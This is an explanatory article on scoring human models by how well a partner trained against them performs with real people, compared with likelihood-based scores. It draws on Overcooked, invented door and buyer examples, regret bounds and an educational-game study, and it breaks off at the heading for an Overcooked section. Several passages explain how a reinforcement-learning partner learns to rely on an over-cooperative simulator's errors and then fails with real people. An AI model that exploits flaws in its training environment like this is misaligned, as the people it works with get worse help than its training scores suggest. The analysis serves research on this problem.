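# Evaluating a human model by how well a partner trained against it performs

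## What does it mean to score a human model by its best response?

A human model is a program that imitates how people act in some task. Researchers build these models to train AI agents that work with people, such as agents that share a kitchen in a video game or help someone write a blog post. These agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that takes far more attempts than any group of volunteers would sit through. So researchers record a modest number of people, fit a human model to the recordings, and train the AI agent (the partner) with the model instead.

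A bad human model can produce a bad partner, so it matters how we evaluate human models. One method tests only prediction, by measuring how much probability the model assigns to what people did in recordings that weren't used to fit it. The other method trains the best partner for the human model, has that partner work with real people on tasks kept out of training, and uses the reward they earn together as the human model's best-response score.

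### The running example: Overcooked

Much of the research uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. At every time step, each player picks one of six actions: moving in one of four directions, standing still, or "interact", which does whatever makes sense with the object in front of the player. Both players get 20 points for each soup served during the 400-step game, no matter who carried the dish.

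The original game has five kitchens, or layouts. In Cramped Room the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a soup alone, and they have to pass things across a counter. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses the same five layouts.

When players share a reward, wrong expectations about the other player can greatly reduce it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a reward of 8 because it assumes the human will choose the best branch, but the human chooses the other branch and both get 1. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects a reward of 3, but it gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. An agent trained only with perfect players can therefore do badly with people in a cooperative kitchen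 game, even though it does fine against them in competitive games like chess.

To get a human model for the kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games per layout, or roughly 18,000 time steps, between pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They then trained a small neural network by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning from recorded states to recorded actions. Each training example comes from one moment of a game. The input is 64 numbers that describe the kitchen from one player's position, mostly the relative positions of the nearest onion, dish, pot and so on, and the label is the action that this player took. The network outputs a probability for each of the six actions, and training raises the probability of the recorded one.

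The cloned cooks sometimes got stuck and repeatedly walked into each other, so Carroll and colleagues added a hand-written rule that made a cook take a random action after three steps in the same position. This rule is part of the human model being evaluated, because the partner trains against the cloned cook and the rule together.

### From two players to one

Formally, the game is a two-player Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a reward R that the players share. A state s describes where the cooks stand and what is in the pots. The transition rule T(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability of the next state s′ when the human does a and the partner does b. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the two actions.

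With two players learning at once, the best move for each keeps changing as the other changes. Fixing the human model M gets rid of that. M supplies a probability M(a | s) for every human action in every state, so one can average the human out of the transition rule:

T′(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ M(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The same averaging turns R into a reward that depends only on the state and b. Since T′ has no second player, the partner can treat the simulated cook as a somewhat unpredictable part of the kitchen, and standard reinforcement learning applies.

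Finding the best response to a fixed human model is still a one-agent problem when the partner lacks information that the human has, but it is harder. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a Minecraft task in which the human knows which house to build and the assistant does not. The problem is partially observable, so the assistant has to work out the goal from what the human does. Conversation has the same structure. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the chatbot's user as the transition rule of the environment, because the user's reply determines the next state of the conversation, and the user's underlying intent is hidden from the assistant.

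A cloned cook follows the same rule throughout the game, but Carroll and colleagues noticed that real players learned their partner's habits as they played and worked around them. A partner trained against a fixed M cannot learn that people will do this.

### The score and how to compute it

Write J(P, H; k) for the expected total reward when partner P works with human H on task k. In general J is E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Overcooked one can set γ to 1, and J is then simply the average number of points after 400 steps. The other two definitions follow:

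BR(M) = the partner P that maximises the average of J(P, M; k) over the training tasks

S(M) = the average of J(BR(M), H; k) over the held-out tasks

BR(M) is the best response to M, and S(M) is M's best-response score. H now stands for real people, so the average is over participants as well as tasks. M enters the second formula only through BR(M), so two human models that lead to the same partner get the same score, no matter how different they look in a replay. A model can be wrong about many things without lowering its score, as long as the errors don't change the partner's behaviour.

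Nobody can compute BR(M) exactly in a large game. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) put a hat on BR to show that it is approximate, and they treat deep reinforcement learning as an approximate way to find a best response. A measured score therefore depends on both the human model and the training run.

1. Fit M to recordings of people, and set some tasks aside. Yang and colleagues, for example, fitted their models on 40 kitchens and tested on five others, while Carroll and colleagues trained and tested on the same five.
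2. Train a partner against M with reinforcement learning. This takes some care. On most layouts, partners that started out with a competent M tended to stand back and let M collect the reward, so Carroll and colleagues had the partner practise with copies of itself first and brought M in gradually.
3. Freeze the partner. If it went on learning during the test, the score would partly reflect what it picked up from the test participants.
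4. Pair the frozen partner with people on the held-out tasks. In the Overcooked user study there were 60 participants, and each one met a single kind of partner, so practice with one kind could not help a participant with another.
5. Average the reward over people and tasks.

To compare two human models, one repeats steps 2 to 5 for each and keeps everything else the same. Suh and colleagues did this for chatbots. Their assistants all started as the same language model and were trained with the same algorithm and judges, and only the simulated user differed.

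### Three rewards that are easy to confuse

Papers in this area report several rewards that involve a human model, and it is worth checking each time who is playing with whom.

The first is the reward that M earns with a copy of itself, J(M, M), which shows whether the model can do the task at all. Yang and colleagues used it to check realism by comparing it with the reward of the humans being imitated. A higher reward is not better here, because two copies of a near-perfect agent sharing a kitchen will far outscore people, which makes the agent a poor model of them. A matching reward is only weak evidence of realism, since, as Yang and colleagues point out, a model that had memorised the recordings would reproduce the human reward exactly.

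The second is the reward BR(M) earns with M, J(BR(M), M), which is the number on the training curve. On the training tasks it should never fall below the first, because the search could have chosen a copy of M as the partner. It may well be much higher, and an over-cooperative M inflates it. Suppose a simulated cook always steps out of the way and always has a clean dish ready when a soup is done. Reinforcement learning will produce a partner that walks straight ahead and never fetches a dish, and together they will serve many soups. A real person sometimes stands in the corridor, and may be off getting an onion when the soup is ready, leaving the partner waiting by the pot. Because training maximises reward with M, the partner tends to learn to rely on any errors in M that make its job easier.

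Suh and colleagues measured the inflation by testing the same untrained assistant with several simulated users. It scored 68.5 out of 100 with a language model instructed to play a user, and 60.9 with a simulator fitted to real users' messages. The role-playing users were more cooperative, which raised the judges' scores.

The third is the reward that BR(M) earns with people, J(BR(M), H). On held-out tasks, this is S(M).

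A strategy's score with the user model it was trained against can be a poor test of the strategy. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) showed this for telephone-style systems that book flights. The study fitted three user models to 697 recorded dialogues and trained a booking strategy against each. A strategy earned 25 points for each of four details it obtained (the two cities, the date and the time) and another 25 for each one it confirmed, and it lost a point for every action it took. The crudest user model chose its reply from the system's last action alone. The strategy trained against it scored 129.9 with that same model, while the best hand-built system in the recordings scored 108.2. With a more sophisticated user model, the same strategy scored 62.9. That second user was still a program, so 62.9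 isn't a best-response score, but the drop shows that a strategy can look better than its competitors simply because it was tested with the model it was trained against.

The gap between the second reward and the third is informative for the same reason. If a partner earns 260 points with M and 110 with people, it has learned to rely on something that M does and people don't. But the gap can't replace the score, because it can be small even when the partner is poor. If M stands in a corner and does nothing, its best response is a partner that cooks alone, which will earn about the same modest reward with M as with a person who keeps out of its way. The gap can also be negative, when people are more skilled than the model or adapt to the partner in ways that the model can't. It can only be calculated if both rewards are on the same scale. In the chatbot experiment, language models graded the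 training conversations from 0 to 10 and people then chose between pairs of replies, so the gap can't be calculated.

### A floor and a ceiling

A raw score of 110 means little to someone who doesn't know the kitchen. Two reference points help.

The floor is the reward that a self-play agent earns with the same humans. A self-play agent trains with copies of itself and uses no human data. In one of Carroll and colleagues' two-pot kitchens, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and would wait there while a person was filling the bottom one. Yang and colleagues note that a self-play agent is a best response to itself. The floor is therefore also a best-response score, for a human model that assumes people play exactly like the agent. A model built from real recordings ought to score higher.

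The ceiling is the reward of a partner that trained on the test-time human itself, which Carroll and colleagues call the "gold standard". It normally sits below what two self-play agents earn together, because no partner can make up for all of the human's mistakes and slowness. The distance between the ceiling and S(M) is the regret: the reward lost by training on M instead of on the person. With both reference points in hand, the normalised score is

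(S − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

so that 0 means no better than self-play and 1 means as good as knowing the human exactly. An invented example: in some kitchen the floor is 80 points and the ceiling is 200, and there are two human models, of which A is over-cooperative.

| | Model with its own copy | Best response with the model | Best response with the test-time human | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
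| Model A | 150 | 260 | 110 | (110 − 80) / 120 = 0.25 |
| Model B | 100 | 180 | 170 | (170 − 80) / 120 = 0.75 |

Someone choosing by the training curves would pick A, which leads by 80 points there, but B leads by 60 with the test-time human. In a slower kitchen with a floor of 20 and a ceiling of 60, a raw score of 50 would also normalise to 0.75. It therefore makes sense to normalise each kitchen separately before averaging, because otherwise the kitchens where soup can be made quickly would have the most influence on the average.

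A normalised score can fall below 0, because the floor is only a reference point. In Yang and colleagues' kitchens, this happened to partners trained against a weak cloned model, which did worse than self-play. Scores can also exceed 1, since the ceiling itself comes from approximate training. When the floor and ceiling are close together, noise of a few soups can change the ratio greatly. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) uses a simpler scheme that needs no ceiling, dividing each reward by the highest that any method reached on that layout. But a self-play agent might already score 0.6 on this scale, and adding a stronger method changes every score.

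Researchers can compute the ceiling only when the test-time human is simulated, because training a partner takes far more games than people can play. To train one partner, Yang and colleagues ran 500 rounds of 200,000 time steps, or 250,000 full games. The Overcooked user study, in which 60 people played five layouts each, produced at most 300. For their gold standard, Carroll and colleagues trained a partner directly with a second behavior-cloned model, fitted to the half of the recordings that the first had not seen. In tests with real people, researchers use other comparisons. Carroll and colleagues plotted the reward of two humans playing together, and Laidlaw and colleagues had an expert human play the assistant's role. Neither is an upper limit, and in some layouts a partner trained with the human model did better with people than people did with each other.

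### The likelihood score

The usual alternative needs no partner and no new participants. Take N recorded human actions that the model has not seen, look up the probability M(aᵢ | sᵢ) that the model gave to each, and average the logarithms. The result, (1/N) Σᵢ log M(aᵢ | sᵢ), is the average log-likelihood, and higher is better. With the sign flipped it is the cross-entropy, which behaviour cloning minimises. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits, and can be read as the effective number of equally likely options under the model. An Overcooked model that gives each of the six actions the same probability has a perplexity of 6, and one that always gives the recorded action probability ½ has a perplexity of 2. *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations* (Pietquin and Hastie, 2012) discusses both perplexity and log-likelihood. Some papers add accuracy. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI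 Coordination Challenge* (2025), on the cooperative card game Hanabi, also reports how often the human's move was among the top 10% or 20% of the model's choices, since in many positions several moves would be equally human.

### Who proposed the best-response score

The idea is older than the chatbots people now apply it to. Pietquin and Hastie credit Ai and Litman (2009) with proposing to train a spoken dialogue system against different simulated users and judge each simulation by how well the resulting system performs with real users. Of the 13 metrics they rate in their survey, only two capture the quality of the strategy a system learns from the simulated user. One is this measure, and the other compares the learned strategy with recorded dialogues. They also note a drawback, a "bootstrapping problem": people build simulated users to avoid trials with real ones, but this measure requires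 such a trial. That seems to be an objection to the effort involved more than to the measure itself. A single trial to grade a simulator may still be worthwhile if many systems then train on that simulator, provided that the grade also holds for those systems.

Overcooked researchers computed versions of the score before any of them argued for using it to grade human models. Carroll and colleagues wanted to know whether having a human model helps at all. Yang and colleagues did compare several human models by how well the resulting partners performed with a simulated human at test time, and afterwards remarked that it is "not obvious how one should judge the quality of human models".

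In May 2026, Suh and colleagues argued explicitly that a user simulator for conversational assistants should be judged by how an assistant trained with it performs with real humans. To show that this can be done, they tested assistants on 283 participants. They measured performance by win rate, the share of comparisons in which participants preferred one assistant's reply to another's, and used the untrained assistant as a baseline instead of a self-play agent. They conceded that the measure is expensive and called for cheaper proxies.

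Other recent work grades simulators differently, sometimes in similar words. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that unrealistic simulated users may push agents in the wrong direction, but its 0–100 index measures how closely a simulator's behaviour and feedback resemble those of real users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses "downstream utility" to mean that simulated users should support reliable comparisons between finished agents. A simulator could meet that standard and still be poor for training, because training, unlike testing a finished agent, steers the agent towards the simulator's weak spots.

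## Why can a model that predicts people better produce a worse partner?

The likelihood score and the best-response score can rank human models in opposite orders, even with unlimited recordings and perfect reinforcement learning. A made-up game with two doors shows this.

In 95% of the time steps, the person waits with probability 0.9 and otherwise looks around, and neither action affects the reward or what happens next. In the other 5%, the person and the partner each pick a door without seeing the other's choice. The person picks left with probability 0.6, and the pair earns 10 points if both pick the same door. A partner that picks left therefore earns 6 points on average in each of these steps, and one that picks right earns 4.

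The table compares the person with three imperfect human models. Rewards are per door step.

| | Waits | Picks left | Excess cross-entropy (nats per step) | Best response picks | Its reward with the model | Its reward with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | left | 6 | 6 |
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.004 | right | 6 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.035 | left | 6 | 6 |
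| Model 3 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.059 | left | 9.9 | 6 |

The excess cross-entropy is a model's cross-entropy minus that of a perfect model, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the person takes action a with probability p(a) and the model gives it probability m(a), the excess in that kind of step is Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/m(a)), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Multiplying by the share of steps gives the figures in the table:

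Model 1: 0.05 × [0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6)] ≈ 0.05 × 0.081 ≈ 0.004

Model 2: 0.95 × [0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2)] ≈ 0.95 × 0.037 ≈ 0.035

Model 3: 0.05 × [0.6 ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.01)] ≈ 0.05 × 1.175 ≈ 0.059

Model 1 has by far the highest likelihood of the three models. Its perplexity is 1.414, close to the 1.408 that a perfect model would reach. But it is the only one whose best response picks the wrong door.

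Model 1 has a better likelihood than Model 2 because likelihood weights each error by how often the situation comes up. Model 2 is slightly wrong in the 95% of steps that don't affect the reward, while Model 1 is wrong in the door steps, the 5% that produce all of it. If door steps made up more than about 31% of the game, Model 2 would have the better likelihood.

That explanation doesn't work for Model 3. Models 1 and 3 are both wrong only about the doors, and Model 3 is much further off, so Model 1 has the better likelihood however common door steps are. But the partner has only two options, and it picks left whenever the model's probability of left is above one half. Model 3's probability of 0.99 is 0.39 too high but still leads the partner to the correct choice, while Model 1's probability of 0.4 is only 0.2 too low but leads it to the wrong one. The best-response score ignores errors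 of any size that leave the partner's choice unchanged.

Likelihood can detect the door error. Over 18,000 steps, about the number Carroll and colleagues recorded per kitchen, a perfect model's total log-likelihood would exceed Model 1's by about 73 nats, far more than chance could explain. The problem arises when every candidate model is imperfect and one has to choose which errors to accept.

### How much can a small error cost?

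A model with small enough errors can't produce a very bad partner, but in a long game the errors have to be tiny for this to hold.

The proof measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. At the doors, Model 1 is at distance 0.2 from the person. Suppose M is within distance e of the person in every state, the game lasts T steps, and each step's reward is between 0 and R.

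Take any fixed partner P and imagine two games running side by side, one with M and one with the person, with the same luck wherever possible. While the two games are still identical, M and the person take different actions in the next step with probability at most e. The probability that the games have come apart by step t is therefore at most t·e. Until then they earn the same, and afterwards they differ by at most R per step. Adding up the steps gives

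|J(P, M) − J(P, H)| ≤ e·R·(1 + 2 + … + T) = e·R·T(T+1)/2

Now let P\* be the best response to the person and P′ the best response to M. The regret splits into three parts:

J(P\*, H) − J(P′, H) = [J(P\*, H) − J(P\*, M)] + [J(P\*, M) − J(P′, M)] + [J(P′, M) − J(P′, H)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no partner does better with M than P′ does. Each outer bracket is at most e·R·T(T+1)/2, so the regret is at most e·R·T(T+1).

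For a single door step with Model 1, T is 1, R is 10 and e is 0.2, which gives a bound of 4 points. The three bracketed terms are 2, −2 and 2, which add up to an actual loss of 2 points. For Model 3, e is 0.39 and the bound is 7.8 points, but the actual loss is 0.

In a 400-step game of Overcooked with e = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 400 × 401 × R = 1604R. The most any pair could earn is 400R, so the bound is useless. It drops below 400R only when e is under about 0.0025. Some of the excess comes from using t·e as a probability, which goes above 1 after step 100. Using the exact expression 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ instead lowers the bound to about 606R, which is still more than any pair could earn.

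*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) proves a similar bound for discounted rewards and constructs examples in which the loss reaches it, so a better proof can't remove the problem in general. In some games, one wrong action ruins the rest of the game.

They also linked the bound to likelihood. In the terms used here, the average total variation distance is at most the square root of half the excess cross-entropy. Guaranteeing an average distance of at most 0.0025 this way would require an excess of at most 0.0000125 nats per step, about 1/300 of Model 1's. Even this would limit only the average distance over recorded states, while the regret bound requires a limit on the distance in every state.

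How the model is fitted may also matter. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) treated the environment as a second agent to imitate, which is literally what it is when the model is of a human. Their error bound grows with the square of the horizon for behaviour cloning, but only in proportion to the horizon for adversarial imitation, where a classifier learns to tell imitations from recordings and the imitator learns to fool it. But these are worst-case bounds, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that adversarial imitation is better overall.

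### States that nobody recorded

The recordings contain only situations that people got into with their partners at the time, and a new partner gets into others. In Overcooked, reinforcement learning might produce a partner that stands by the pot holding a dish for 15 steps. If nobody in the recordings did this, the cloned cook's behaviour around such a partner is a guess, and testing on held-out data from the same recordings can't show whether the guess is right.

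In Ross and Bagnell's simulated helicopter example, a controller trained on a model fitted to flights near the desired path flies off into regions where the model is inaccurate. Their bound includes as a factor the largest ratio between how often the new controller visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. This ratio can be arbitrarily large, and nobody can know it before training the controller. Training also tends to increase the ratio, because it steers the controller towards rarely recorded situations where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

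*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) quotes a bound by Xu and colleagues that separates the two sources of error. One term depends on how well the model predicts the recorded data, and the other on how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. Predicting the data better shrinks only the first term. Keeping the new partner close to the recorded partners would shrink the second, but Wei and colleagues point out that the aim is usually to improve on them.

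Weighting errors by frequency can be valid. A version of the argument above in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights each state's error by the probability of reaching that state. The likelihood score weights errors by how often states appear in the recordings, but for a human model the relevant frequencies are those in the new partner's games with people.

The model's own mistakes can also lead it into states that were never recorded. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-Psych-Agent*, note that when researchers replay a person's recorded history and ask a model for the next action, the model's earlier mistakes don't affect what happens next, because each prediction starts from what the person really did. Suppose a cloned cook behaves perfectly except that in each step it has a 1% chance of walking into a corner. People never go there, so it hasn't learned how to get out, and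 it stays. On recordings, this flaw adds only about 0.01 nats per step to its prediction loss, which makes it a better predictor than Model 2. In a simulated 400-step game, it will spend about 300 steps in the corner on average, so the best response to it is a partner that has learned to cook alone.

Here e is 0.01 in every recorded state and close to 1 in the corner. Ross and Bagnell suggest running the current policy in the real system, adding the new data to the old, refitting the model and repeating. With a human model, each round would require people to play with an unfinished partner.

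### What follows an action when the partner chooses it

The data can be misleading even for situations that appear often in the recordings. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, give the example of a negotiation, where people may concede when they already expect to agree. A model fitted to their conversations learns that agreement follows concessions, but not whether a concession would help with a reluctant person.

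In an invented example, half of all buyers are eager and half are reluctant. At any price, eager buyers accept 80% of the time and reluctant buyers accept 20% of the time. Sellers can hear which buyers are eager, and to close the deal they lower the price for 90% of the eager buyers and 10% of the reluctant ones. The transcripts don't record tone of voice. In them, 74% of buyers who were offered the lower price accept, compared with 26% of those who weren't. A human model with these two probabilities predicts the transcripts as well as any model could without information about tone of voice.

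If a sale is worth 10 at full price and 7 at the lower price, then under this model lowering the price is worth 5.2 on average and holding firm is worth 2.6. The best response to the model is therefore always to lower the price. But price doesn't affect these buyers' decisions, and half of them accept either way, so lowering it actually earns 3.5 on average and holding firm earns 5. In this case the human model produces the wrong partner even though it has the best achievable likelihood.

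Recordings give P(Y | h, a), the probability of response Y after history h when someone was observed taking action a. Choosing an action requires P(Y | h, do(a)), where do(a) means that the system sets the action itself. Jiang and Wang list three conditions for estimating the second probability from recordings: the history must include everything that influenced both the action and the response, the action must be well defined, and the data must cover it.

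The same problem could occur in Overcooked. Two people who have played for a while may settle into a routine in which one waits at the counter and the other passes onions. A snapshot of the kitchen doesn't show the routine, so a cloned cook may learn that people pass onions to whoever stands at the counter. A new partner that stands there at the start of the game may get no onions from a real person.

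Jiang and Wang checked how often researchers test predictions of this second kind. They looked for experiments in which the system or the experimenter chose an action, a real person responded, and the researchers compared a forecast with that response. They examined 113 works from 1999 to 2026 and could classify the main evaluation in 106. Of these, 40 measured task success, 32 predicted what followed actions in recordings, and 25 inferred what another agent was thinking or feeling at the time. The other 9 measured a person's response to a chosen action, but only 2 of them also tested a forecast properly. In one, Mandel and colleagues (2014) studied an educational game and found that better held-out likelihood came with a worse teaching policy. The other was about people's trust in robots. None of the 25 works on language models included a qualifying experiment.

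These counts describe only the sample. One of the two authors coded the full set, starting from classifications that language models had proposed, and both direct tests turned up only in a later, targeted search. But the second author independently regraded the decisive cases and identified the same two tests.

The best-response score involves chosen actions, but it measures task success. An assistant can get a good deal without predicting anyone accurately, as Model 3 does with the doors. Jiang and Wang propose a one-turn experiment to test the forecasts themselves. The model first logs a forecast for each of two moves the system could make, which are making a concession and restating its offer with a reason. The system then picks one at random. The model passes only if it beats both a forecast that ignores the move and one that ignores the conversation. This experiment needs new participants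 but no trained partner.

### The same problem with models of machines

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. Training against a human model is a special case in which the uncertain part of the environment is a person. Researchers in this field have known for years that a model that predicts better can produce a worse agent.

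Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained for likelihood and the controller for reward, and nothing ensures that improving one improves the other. They compared likelihood and reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models with higher likelihood on expert runs tended to lead to higher reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data from across the whole range of states.

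They also attacked one of the cart models by searching for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in held-out likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that a good predictor can be a bad model to plan with. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because they searched for this one deliberately.

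Lambert and colleagues partly fixed this by giving more weight in training to data near the best path. This helped when data was scarce, but it required knowing the best path in advance. Reweighting also addresses only the frequency problem, so it would favour Model 2 over Model 1 but would not favour Model 3 over Model 1.

The problem persists. Wei and colleagues found 46 papers that propose solutions, and they describe how it can arise in self-driving cars, where one team may build the module that forecasts how others will move and another team may build the controller. Both modules can pass their own tests and still fail when combined. More recently, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often tolerable on a single task but critical when the environment changes. This matters for a partner because its environment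 changes every time it meets a new person.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) explains what a model needs to get right for planning. Planning methods repeatedly compute a Bellman update, which is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always produce the same updates. Planning with either one then gives the same result. Grimm and colleagues proved that the model with the highest likelihood can fail to be value equivalent to the real environment even when another model in the same class is, because maximizing likelihood results in a compromise across all possible uses of the model. In their experiments, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained for likelihood,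 especially when the models were too small to represent everything.

Model 2 is value equivalent to the person for every partner, because waiting or looking around affects neither the reward nor the next state. Model 3 isn't, because it predicts 9.9 points for the left door when the true value is 6. The best-response score is therefore even less strict than value equivalence, since it only requires the best choice under the model to be the right one, even if the predicted reward is badly wrong.

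### The case for likelihood

The most obvious advantage of likelihood is that it can be computed on existing data. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) used ten published datasets to compare five kinds of model of how people play simple two-player games. They fitted each model on one part of the data and scored it on the rest. Anyone with another model can score it on the same data without recruiting participants.

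A model's likelihood also doesn't depend on the reward. Suppose that meeting at the right-hand door is now worth 20 points, while the left is still worth 10. The best choice is right, which earns an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, against 6 for left. The best responses to Models 1 and 2 both pick right and earn 8. The best response to Model 3 picks left, because the model gives the person only a 1% chance of going right, and it earns 6. Model 3, which has the lowest likelihood, now also produces the worst partner. A best-response score under one reward can be a poor predictor of the score under another, even when the people are the same.

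Likelihood also rewards a model for giving the true probabilities. If the person picks left 60% of the time, a model gets the best expected likelihood by giving left a probability of 0.6. Statisticians call such a measure proper. Accuracy isn't proper, because a model that always predicts left will be right more often than one that predicts left 60% of the time. The best-response score isn't proper either, because Models 2 and 3 tie. True probabilities matter if the partner will later face other rewards, or if people will use the human model for something besides training a partner, such as estimating how often users will get stuck.

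d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, accept log-likelihood for training but argue against it for reporting results. A perfect model doesn't score zero, so the number doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. A model that predicts 60% can get a better score on a group where 90% chose that option than on a group where 60% did. And a model that gives zero probability to something a person did gets an infinitely bad score, however good it is otherwise. They recommend the squared difference between the predicted and observed frequencies.

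That recommendation fits experiments where many people face the same choice. In a kitchen or a conversation, the same situation hardly ever recurs, so there are no observed frequencies to compare with. d'Eon and colleagues also say that any proper measure is enough for large neural networks. The objection about zero probabilities still matters for hand-written human models. A script that always does the same thing in the same state will eventually get a likelihood of zero, but one can still train a partner against it and measure the best-response score.

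### When the two scores must agree

A perfect human model has zero excess cross-entropy, and it also has zero regret if the best response to it is exact. But a model with zero excess cross-entropy on recordings is sure to produce the best partner only if the recordings cover every state that the new partner can bring about and the model's inputs include everything that the person's actions depend on. The second condition fails in the example with the buyers.

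An imperfect model still leads to zero regret if its errors are small compared with the best partner's lead over the others. The regret bound guarantees that the best partner is chosen if it beats every other partner by more than e·R·T(T+1) points with the person. In the doors example, the lead is 2 points and the bound is 20e, so any model within 0.1 of the person's probabilities is accurate enough. In a 400-step game, many partners will earn almost the same, so the condition can't realistically be met, but choosing a nearly equal partner loses few points.

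Mixing the person's own behaviour into a model never lowers either score, at least on the tasks used for training. Suppose a model N plays each game entirely as the person would or entirely as some model M would, with the choice made at random at the start. N's reward with any partner is then a weighted average of the person's and M's rewards with that partner. The best response to N does at least as well with N as the best response to M does, and it can't do better with M, so it must do at least as well with the person. N also gives recorded games at least as high an expected log-likelihood as M does.

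Two models fitted to real data are unlikely to be related like this. They usually have different errors in different places, like the three models of the doors.

Testing with more rewards also brings the two measures closer together. Grimm and colleagues showed that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models remain value equivalent to the environment, until only the true one is left. Something similar happens with the doors if the prize for meeting on the left stays at 10 and the prize on the right varies. The best response to the person switches from left to right when the right-hand prize reaches 15. The best response to Model 1 switches at about 6.7, and the best response to Model 3 switches at 990. Only a model that gives left a probability of exactly 0.6 leads to the best choice for every right-hand prize, and that model also has the highest expected likelihood.

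## What happened when researchers measured both scores?

The doors and the buyers are made-up examples, but four experiments with working human models come close to measuring both scores. In an educational game and one of two Overcooked studies, the human model with the better likelihood led to a worse partner. In the other Overcooked study, and among chatbot simulators of different sizes, the same model did best on both scores. The three game experiments date from 2014 to 2022 and used small models. The chatbot experiment, from May 2026, used language models and best reflects how people build simulators now.

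### A fractions game

*Refraction* is a puzzle game in which children split laser beams to give each spaceship the right fraction of power. It teaches seven concepts, such as halves, ninths and spatial reasoning, each in a set of two to four levels. Many players quit early. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) looked for a way to keep them playing through the choice of the next concept. The partner is the program that chooses the concepts, and the human model is a model of the student. The program makes six choices per player, and its score is the number of concepts the player completes after the first.

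For about six weeks, the game chose each concept at random from those allowed at that point, and 11,300 players on the educational website BrainPOP reached the first choice. Random choices can't depend on a student's hidden mood or ability, so these recordings don't have the flaw in the buyers' transcripts.

The student models were hidden Markov models, which assume that a student is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. Each state has its own typical style of play and its own chance of quitting, and the next state depends on the current one and on the concept taught. The fitting procedure finds the states that best explain the recordings, without anyone labeling them in advance. Mandel and colleagues reduced 4,500 measurements of each student's play to a few numbers, fitted models with 5, 10, 15 and 20 states, and computed a teaching policy from each.

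They then used only the recordings to estimate how much each policy would earn with real students. Their method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to players whose random concepts matched what the policy would have chosen. If three concepts are allowed at each of the first two choices, one player in nine will match by chance, so each match counts nine times. Because the method uses the rewards of real players and no simulated student, the result is an estimate of the best-response score.

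On held-out players, the log-likelihood kept rising as the number of states went from 5 to 20, but the estimated reward peaked sharply at 10 states and was lower at 15 and 20. Mandel and colleagues plotted both scores on a common scale from 0 to 1 and didn't report the size of the drop in points. The larger models got better at predicting details of play that didn't help to choose the next concept. Overfitting can't explain the drop in reward, because the larger models' predictions improved on held-out players too.

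A live test followed, with 2,000 new players divided equally between four ways of choosing concepts:

- at random
- in the order that the game's designers had chosen
- in a fixed order extracted from the 10-state model's policy
- with the 10-state model's policy itself, which adapted to each player.

The adaptive policy earned 0.38 points (32%) more per player than the random and designers' orders, or roughly 1.6 completed concepts instead of 1.2. It was the only one of the three alternatives that did significantly better than random choice (p = 0.002). The designers' order did slightly worse than random.

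So the model with the highest estimated reward did produce a good teaching policy. But no policy from a 15-state or 20-state model was tested on live players, so the claim that better prediction led to worse teaching depends on estimates from recordings. Those estimates are unbiased, and all four live results fell within their 95% confidence intervals, but the intervals were wide. The policies were also only approximate best responses. The planner gave each reward half the weight of the one before it, to avoid relying on unreliable long-range predictions, but the final score weighted all rewards equally. Some of the drop at 15 and 20 states could therefore come from the planner rather than the student models.

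### Overcooked with real players

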